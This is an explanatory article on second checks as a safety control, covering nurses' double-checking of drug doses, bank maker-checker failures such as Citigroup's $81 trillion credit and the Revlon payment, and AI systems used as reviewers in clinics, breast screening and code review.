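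The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Its policy told nurses not to share details of the drug before or during the check, and a flow chart explained each nurse's role. Nurses nearly always made a second check, but it was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%), one nurse primed the other by sharing details. For the remaining 231 (6.5%), nurses skipped the check or left out part of it. The researchers classed a check as primed if nurses shared information at any step, so some primed checks were partly independent.

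Doses with a second check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). They also found no link between checking and how serious the errors could have been.

The error rates are so high partly because error was defined broadly, to include any departure from the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and wrong doses. A second check may do little about some of these errors. For example, if a nurse does not know how to dilute a drug, the colleague checking may not know either.

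A modest benefit is still possible. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds, and the comparison group had only 231 doses. If nurses skipped the check mainly on doses they found easy, those doses would have had fewer errors anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of checking the others.

The cost of the second check is clearer. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find that nurse. That is 107 hours per 1,000 doses, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital, which the researchers valued at roughly A$2.7 million a year.

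### When nurses chose to check

For the other 1,577 doses, which included vitamins, creams and oral antibiotics, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416, and these doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). The raw rates were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. Most of the difference came from wrong-dose errors.

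Only seven of these 416 checks were independent, so priming cannot fully explain why the mandatory checks seemed to have so little effect. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, perhaps about a calculation, which the colleague then examines closely. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, which fits this explanation.

But the result may also reflect selection. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to ask may also have had time to prepare the dose properly. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for multitasking and experience but had no measure of how careful each nurse was. Careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer errors, in which case the checks themselves prevented fewer errors than the result suggests.

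The comparison may also understate the benefit of second checks if nurses asked for help with the doses they found hardest. To settle the question, a hospital would have to choose at random which doses got a second check.

### Other trials and reviews

Other research has not settled whether double-checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) found 13 hospital studies and rated three as good. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no link between double-checking and errors, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

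Westbrook and colleagues describe a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, one of the few randomised tests of double-checking. Douglass's team assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks and planted errors in the task. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. A second check seemed to help, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

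These pairs caught slightly more errors than the formula for independent checkers predicts. If one nurse misses 91% of errors, two independent nurses should miss 83%, but the pairs missed 67%. With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the gap. Still, talking may sometimes help, because one nurse's doubt can make the other look again.

### Why nurses skip or shorten checks

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses double-check and four on attempts to increase double-checking. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 41 said interruptions got in the way, 40 cited staff shortages and workload, and 31 cited the lack of a second nurse.

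In an observational study at a British children's hospital, nurses followed the policy at least 90% of the time on 11 of its 15 steps. But the two nurses in a pair worked out the dose separately only 30% of the time. An independent check is probably most useful at that step.

Nurses also decide for themselves which doses need a check. In Dutch hospitals, nurses told researchers they were more likely to ask for one if the drug was risky, the patient's condition was complicated or the calculation was hard, and less likely if they had given the drug often. This saves time for the dangerous cases, but slips tend to happen in familiar work, where nurses feel the least need for help.

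Technology can make checks easier or harder. Dutch nurses said that bar codes and electronic records saved time by automating several steps. But in Sydney, the odds that nurses made a mandatory check were 28% lower with electronic medication records than with paper charts. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that this was because both nurses had to log in to sign off the dose.

Attempts to improve checking had mixed results. An American rehabilitation hospital gave nurses stickers to sign when they checked a colleague's insulin dose. Recorded checks rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks, though a signature does not show how carefully the nurse looked. A Malaysian unit for newborns retrained its nurses and introduced a written procedure, but second checks of calculations fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers mainly blamed the difficulty of finding a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt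 busy colleagues, problems that training could not fix.

An American children's hospital had more success when two people began checking infusion pump settings at its imaging sites. Staff tested changes in 24 rounds and eventually built the check into the pause that teams already took before a procedure, which gave both people a set time to do it. The project measured errors caught as well as signatures. The share of pumps that two people checked rose from zero to 90%, and staff found and corrected four programming errors before the drug reached the patient, with no meaningful delays.

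Zhao and colleagues recommend independent checks, mandatory only for higher-risk drugs and situations. They cite Koyama's review as evidence that independent checks catch more dosing errors than primed ones, but note that no study in that review compared error rates by type of check. So the case for independence is based more on reasoning about how people share errors than on trials in hospitals.

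### Maker-checker approval and the $81 trillion credit

Banks call their version of this arrangement maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and the software holds it until another, the checker, approves it. The software can ensure that two different people sign, which is harder to guarantee on a hospital ward, but it cannot make the checker read the payment. The checker usually sees the completed entry, so this is a primed check by design.

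In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) recounts the Financial Times report that revealed the error. Two employees missed it, and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank posted it. The second employee was assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, according to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). The bank took several hours to reverse the entry.

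No money left the bank. Citigroup told Fortune that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. It did not confirm the amount.

Anyone can see without specialist knowledge that $81 trillion is wrong, since it is more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500. The checker may not have read the amount, or may have read it without taking it in. The third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, which were an effect of the error, and so could find it even though two colleagues had overlooked the entry itself.

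Comparing balances catches an error only after the entry takes effect. Ninety minutes was soon enough to reverse a credit between two of Citigroup's own accounts, but it might have been too late for a payment to another bank. A hard stop on the amount would have caught the error sooner, without a third person.

Cases like this cannot show how often maker-checker approval works, because wrong payments that a checker rejects rarely make the news. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. These were errors that the bank had processed but could still recover, so the count excludes any that a checker stopped first.

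### The Revlon payment

Four years earlier, three people at Citibank, part of Citigroup, had approved a payment that did leave the bank. Citibank handled payments to the lenders on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, most of it principal that was not due for another three years.

*Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, an article by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it and an approver gave the final sign-off, but none of them noticed the error.

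Part of the problem was how staff had to enter the payment. The easiest method in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to record the loan as fully repaid, which triggered the interest payments, and divert the principal to an internal account. Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless staff overrode that default, according to another law firm's article, Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*.

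The appeals court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) relies on the trial judge's findings about what happened next. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields. The maker entered it in only one. The checker and the approver also believed one was enough, although the software's instructions listed all three. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not show the amount. Since the staff expected to send interest to the lenders, the warning gave them little reason to stop.

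This was a mistake, in Reason's sense, because the maker entered what they intended. The screen matched the plan when the checker and approver compared them. An independent check would probably have failed as well, because each of the three, setting up the payment alone, would have filled in the same single field.

Adding reviewers does little when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that a maker gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and that each of two reviewers, working independently, would miss 10% of errors. If all three are independent, one wrong payment in 100,000 gets through (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1). With high dependence at both reviews, each reviewer misses 55% of the errors that reach them, and about one in 3,300 gets through (0.001 × 0.55 × 0.55). With complete dependence, one in 1,000 gets through, the same rate as with no review.

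A person who compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million it meant to send would have seen the error, even without understanding Flexcube. But the payments would have looked correct to someone who checked them only against the loan records because, according to Armstrong Teasdale, they matched to the penny what Revlon owed in principal and interest.

The error was expensive to reverse because the managers of some of the lenders' funds refused to return about $500 million. In February 2021, the trial court ruled that they could keep it. Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports that the appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders in the dispute by that December, according to the case record in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

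### Shared responsibility, seniority and time pressure

People often do less when they think somebody else could act, a tendency called diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

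Checking a dose is very different from responding to an emergency, so the effect may not be the same size. But each person in a double-check has a similar reason to be less careful. The nurse who prepares the dose may expect a colleague to catch any error, and the colleague may assume the nurse got it right.

THERP's formulas describe only the second person's misses, so they leave out any loss of care by the first. Suppose a nurse working alone makes 10 errors in 1,000 doses. A second nurse who misses 55% of errors would let 5.5 through. If the first nurse becomes less careful because of the second check and makes 18 errors, 9.9 would get through, almost as many as with no second nurse.

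Repetition can make the check automatic too. Westbrook and colleagues describe a cancer centre in Singapore that stopped requiring double-checks over concern that they had become a "ritualistic chant". An earlier attempt to make the checks more independent had failed. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. The drop is somewhat reassuring, but it does not prove that the change was safe, because staff do not report every error.

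Seniority matters because a checker has to be willing to disagree. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested this with nurses on hospital wards. A man the nurses did not know telephoned, said he was a doctor and ordered 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label gave the maximum daily dose as 10. Twenty-one of 22 nurses were ready to give it when the researchers stopped them.

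The result depended a lot on the circumstances. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, they used a drug that the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of the 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Nurses may therefore find it easier to challenge an order if they know the drug and can ask someone else about it.

Zhao and colleagues report that some junior nurses hesitated to ask for a check because they worried about annoying senior colleagues or appearing to question their expertise. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some nurses who voiced a concern received false reassurance from the second nurse. Such a check is worse than none because it removes a doubt that might have stopped the error.

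Senior sign-off, which Amazon has used for AI-assisted code, reduces the pressure on the checker to defer to the person being checked. But a senior person with a long queue has less time for each item, and the junior person may assume that the checker will send back anything wrong.

Evidence on time pressure comes mostly from observing nurses at work. In Sydney, the odds that nurses did a mandatory check were 50% higher at weekends than on weekdays, perhaps because colleagues were easier to find. In the simulation, some second nurses hurried the first nurse. Neither result shows how many more errors people miss when they have less time, but a nurse who has left their own patients to check someone else's drug has a reason to be quick.

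### Where a second person is worth the cost

A second check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. Let p be the share of entries that contain an error, m the second checker's miss rate, L the harm from an error that gets through and C the cost of a check. If the first person is just as careful either way, the check is worth making when

p × (1 − m) × L > C.

Suppose that 10 doses in 1,000 contain a serious error, and that 1,000 checks take 107 hours of nursing time, as they did at the Sydney hospital. A checker who misses 55% of errors catches 4.5 of the 10, or one for every 24 hours of nursing time. An independent checker who misses 10% catches nine, or one for every 12 hours if the checks take no longer. Either amount of time would be reasonable to spend on preventing a fatal overdose of insulin, but not on correcting the dose of a vitamin.

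Limiting the requirement to dangerous drugs also leaves more time for each check. The Sydney hospital's policy called for about 1,250 checks a day. Requiring only the 200 most important would reduce the staff time needed from 133 hours a day to about 21. The hospital could use some of the saved time to make those checks independent and some to prepare drugs more carefully.

Software should take over the checks it can do reliably, such as matching a wristband to an order or rejecting an $81 trillion credit. People are more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether the dose makes sense for this patient or whether the payment matches what the client asked for.

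A second person helps more if they know something the first does not, or look at different evidence. A pharmacist is more likely than another nurse from the same ward to notice a misunderstanding that the ward's nurses share. In a bank, one employee can review the payment instruction while another compares the expected total with the cash about to leave the bank. Some tasks also make it easy for people to work separately, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram.

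A second look by the same person may be enough to catch simple slips. Researchers have proposed that one nurse check each step twice, which avoids interrupting a colleague. This might catch a misread label or a misplaced decimal point, but it would not have prevented the Revlon payment, because the maker would have repeated the mistake.

An organisation that requires a second check has to provide the second person. If a ward cannot spare another nurse, dropping the requirement is safer than collecting signatures for checks that nobody did, because whoever handles the drug next may take a signature as proof that somebody checked it.

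## AI as the second reviewer

When an AI reviews an operator's work, the operator first enters a diagnosis or an order, and the software sends it to a model with the rest of the record. The model returns a severity level, usually with a reason and a suggested correction, and the operator changes the entry or keeps it. Unlike a human reviewer, the model can read every record without taking a colleague away from other patients.

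Penda Health runs AI Consult, one of the most closely studied systems of this kind, in its clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, clinical officers with AI Consult made fewer errors. A randomised trial later in 2025 did not find that their patients did significantly better.

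### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs inside Penda's electronic records. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, it starts whenever the clinical officer finishes typing in one of five fields (the patient's complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on. The software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model, with a summary of local guidelines and examples for each severity level. An answer takes about three seconds.

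| Signal | Meaning | What the clinical officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

A red alert is still a soft warning, because the clinical officer can acknowledge it without changing anything. If they change the entry, the model checks it again and returns a new colour. In one case, a red alert led a clinical officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

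Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In the first version, clinical officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick late in the process, because without it clinical officers waited in case an alert was still coming.

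The severity levels needed adjusting too. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs, since a diagnosis depends on them. But the model also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but resolving them would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally kept. Penda relaxed that threshold so that staff would not start ignoring the alerts.

AI Consult's model sees the clinical officer's diagnosis before it comments, which may prime it to agree whether or not the diagnosis is right. In a Stanford-led trial, an AI did echo the clinicians whose answers it saw.

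### The 2025 study and getting clinicians to act

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for March and April, after staff had a month to get used to the tool.

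| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. So the tool prevented many errors, but about half of its users' visits still had one. The physicians applied a demanding standard, and they often disagreed about whether a record contained an error.

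The physicians also judged the notes rather than the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Note length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the physicians also found fewer unsuitable medicines in the AI group.

At first, clinicians largely ignored the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was still red. It could also do this for the comparison group, where AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", logging its responses without showing them. In the first weeks the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference.

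Penda responded by having respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and coach others every week. Managers told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how that compared with their peers, which surprised many clinicians. Managers also praised those who used the tool well, and asked clinicians to write notes during the visit because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine. Unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% of visits in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

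The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 13% afterwards. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but during the first month engineers also fixed a fault that had slowed responses, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Coaching also did not work on everyone, as the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved were slipping back by the end.

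Some clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. Such learning is an advantage over a dose limit, which usually corrects one order at a time.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. That is roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time for each treatment error avoided (3.4 minutes × 14 visits), though the tool also prevented other errors in that time.

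A green tick was weak evidence that the work was correct. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's final verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. A clinician who reads the tick as approval may therefore overlook an error the model missed.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. None described harm caused by AI Consult's advice, but some described alerts that did not prevent harm. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after the system logged red alerts that no clinician could see.

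In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse it.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran the stronger test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group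 the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

Records were better with AI Consult, as in the first study. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in several decisions, including whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment and whether malnourished children were diagnosed. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

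The trial may have understated what the tool can do. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas Penda had coached its staff heavily in the earlier study. The trial also began in the same network four days after that study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have already used AI Consult for weeks and kept the habits they learned from it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

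The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, and Zimmerman clinic ended up supplying 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the comparison group, while Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

Suppose AI cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the AI group's patients attend clinic A, where failures are more common. The AI group could then have a higher overall failure rate than the group without AI.

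| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 168 failures in 7,000 patients (2.4%) | 120 in 4,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 24 in 3,000 (0.8%) | 60 in 6,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 192 in 10,000 (1.92%) | 180 in 10,000 (1.80%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Differences between clinicians, some of whom saw far more patients than others, could distort the raw rates in the same way. The trial's adjusted analysis allows each clinic and clinician to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies much less on comparing a high-risk clinic with a low-risk one.

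The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the researchers had planned to use it. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

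### Good advice, partly followed

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate, at least to some degree, in 4.2%. These ratings cover only the alerts that appeared, so they do not measure how many errors the model missed.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Even if every refusal was unjustified, there were at least 484 cases in which the clinician followed some or all of the advice and the panel still disagreed with the decision. Most of these were probably partial fixes that left out something important.

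The advice here was mostly good, unlike drug interaction warnings, many of which are irrelevant and which clinicians override four times in five. Clinicians in the 2025 study had mentioned alert fatigue, but they had also complained that the model kept changing its recommendations. One said that it flagged injections in red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Safe advice can also be hard to act on in a clinic that lacks the drug or test it calls for.

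### Breast screening

The best evidence that AI review can improve detection comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The trial compared this with a system that used AI to determine how many radiologists should read each mammogram and to mark suspicious areas.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see the AI's marks, but only after first reading the images without them. They were told to recall women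 in the top 1% of risk scores for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The AI assessed examinations before the radiologist did, rather than afterwards. It replaced the second reader for about nine examinations in ten and assisted the radiologists with the riskiest ones. Among the first 80,000 women, this cut the number of readings by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, covering nearly 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

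| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would increase interval cancers by no more than 20%. It met that standard, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. It did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* leads with "fewer missed cancer cases". The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

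The AI both sorted and marked the examinations, and the trial did not measure the effect of each job separately. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase cancer detection by itself. Radiologists presumably found the extra cancers by using the scores and marks to decide where to look hardest and which women to recall. A hospital that buys the software only to mark images, or only to reduce the number of readings, should not expect the same results.

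The second reader in this region also sees the first reader's assessment, although European guidelines call for two independent readings, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. The AI was therefore compared with a second reader who had seen the first reader's assessment, and it might have looked less impressive against two radiologists who read separately. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI's check was independent. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and any examination the AI scored above a set risk went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' readings but saves no reading time.

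Older software for marking mammograms produced many more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read a test set of 120 cases with and without the software. It made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With it, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

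If those changes carried over to ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, using the software would lead to 0.6 more cancers found and about 70 more healthy women recalled per 1,000 screened. A test set full of difficult cases probably exaggerates both numbers. Still, the contrast with MASAI is large, because the share of false alarms did not rise in that trial. MASAI's newer AI was more accurate, and radiologists saw its marks on only about the riskiest 30% of examinations.

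Mammograms also suit an AI reviewer because a radiologist answers one narrow question from an image, and most wrong answers come to light within two years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI points out something visible. A clinical officer at Penda, by contrast, has to decide what to ask, what to test for and what to prescribe, and an AI reviewer can work only from what the officer writes down.

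### When AI reviews work that AI drafted

Organisations also use AI to check code, reports and analyses that another AI wrote. Researchers usually test these reviewers by planting known errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers find.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten human-written psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI systems. The test measures the same skill a second reviewer needs. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

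In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something instead of changing it. One deletion was a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reader would ask about the missing statement, because researchers can hide unfavourable results by leaving measures out. Similarly, an AI reviewer may notice a wrong dose in a discharge letter more readily than a missing instruction to stop an old drug.

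The systems also tended to miss the same errors. If all eleven had missed errors independently, the chance of every one missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500 (the product of their miss rates), and between them they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Several systems were versions of the same model, and some errors were harder than others. Both create dependence, which the formulas for human checkers are also meant to account for.

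The test did not measure false alarms, and the better systems tended to make more comments. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may have pointed out real faults in the original papers, but somebody has to read them all to find out. Litvak also used AI to help write the errors and to judge whether a comment matched one, and checked only some of this work by hand.

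### Does a different model help?

If one model drafts a report, a second model might notice errors that the first tends to miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five planted errors in each. Reviewers saw only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it.

Claude, reviewing in a new session, found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. The benefit may therefore have come more from adding a stronger reviewer than from adding a different one.

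Song's figures also show that different models do not miss errors independently. Together, the two models found 85 of the 150 errors, while two independent reviewers with the same detection rates would find about 96. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, they would agree by chance about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

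In Song's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker, low-cost model from a different company, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude was ahead on code, and GPT-5.4 was ahead on documents.

These results are tentative. Song used an automatic scoring method that nobody checked by hand, and the 56.7% comes from one of the more favourable pairings. Across all pairings, mixed reviews found 45–57% of errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%. Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. For important work, a second model can supplement a check against an outside source, such as running the code or comparing the totals with the bank balance, but it is a poor replacement.

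### Trusting another tool's all-clear

AI reviewers often receive other tools' output and can trust it too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this in software that looks for security flaws. They gave eleven model configurations pairs of functions from real programs, one with a flaw and one with it fixed. Each function came with notes from an analysis tool, which the researchers made false in some tests.

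When the false note claimed that a missing safety check was present, models tended to accept it and became less likely to report the flaw, by up to 19 percentage points. Accuracy never fell significantly when the note claimed that an existing check was missing. The models looked for the check in the code, found it and disputed the note.

An AI reviewer placed after an automatic check can add less protection than it appears to, just as a pharmacist adds less when they relax because the ordering software accepted a dose.

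Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. One form of instruction worked well in the first tests but failed on new examples. A better method was to check each of the tool's claims against the code in a separate step, then show the reviewer which ones were wrong. For one model, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false reassurance and did not lower it when the notes were true. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

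Liu and Gao also found that true notes improved accuracy by only about two points. A reviewer that never saw the notes would therefore have lost very little accuracy on this task and avoided the false reassurance. When the notes contain facts that the reviewer cannot find elsewhere, such as a laboratory result, those facts have to be included and somebody has to verify them.

### Problems outside the assigned task

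An AI reviewer given a narrow task may not mention a more serious problem in the same material. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans. Each included a lung nodule (a small lump) and a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart. When Shin asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned the life-threatening finding in between 8% and 53% of cases.

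A hospital that asks an AI to assess nodules would also want to hear about a collapsed lung, so the omissions matter even though the models did as they were told. Human specialists make the same kind of omission. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla that researchers had added.

Some newer models still have the problem. In a smaller test, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding when its task concerned the nodule, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, even when instructed not to. An organisation therefore has to test the model it plans to use with the instructions it plans to give.

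A second review with a broader question worked better. Shin gave another model the scan description and the narrow report, and asked whether the report had left out anything critical. The second model recovered the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. It also raised an alert in 3 of 24 cases where nothing dangerous was missing.

At that false-alarm rate, if one report in 100 omitted a critical finding in ordinary use and the reviewer caught every omission, only about one alert in 13 would be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable for collapsed lungs, provided that someone has time to read the alerts. The cases were short written descriptions, and language models judged the answers, so results on real scans may differ.

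### From caught errors to better outcomes

An AI reviewer can catch many errors and still make little difference to patients. To prevent harm, it has to flag an error that would have caused harm, and the operator has to correct it in time. Roughly,

Harm prevented = harmful errors × share flagged × share corrected in time.

Suppose 1,000 visits contain 20 harmful errors. A reviewer that flags 70% of them identifies 14. If clinicians fix half of those in time, seven patients benefit. Improving the model so that it flags 90% would help two more patients, but getting clinicians to fix 80% of the original alerts would help about four more. In Penda's case, improving how clinicians respond may be worth more than improving the model.

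The formula counts only harmful errors, which seem to be a small minority of all errors. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of Penda's visits, but treatment failed within 14 days for only about 2% of patients. Many people recover from a cough whether or not they receive the right medicine. An unnecessary antibiotic may cause harm later, or to somebody else, by helping resistant bacteria spread.

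This helps explain how both Penda studies can be right. Suppose treatment errors caused all 20 failures per 1,000 patients in the comparison group. Cutting those errors by 13%, as in the 2025 study, would prevent about 2.6 failures per 1,000. The trial enrolled enough patients to detect a fall of 10 per 1,000, so it would probably have missed a benefit this small. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

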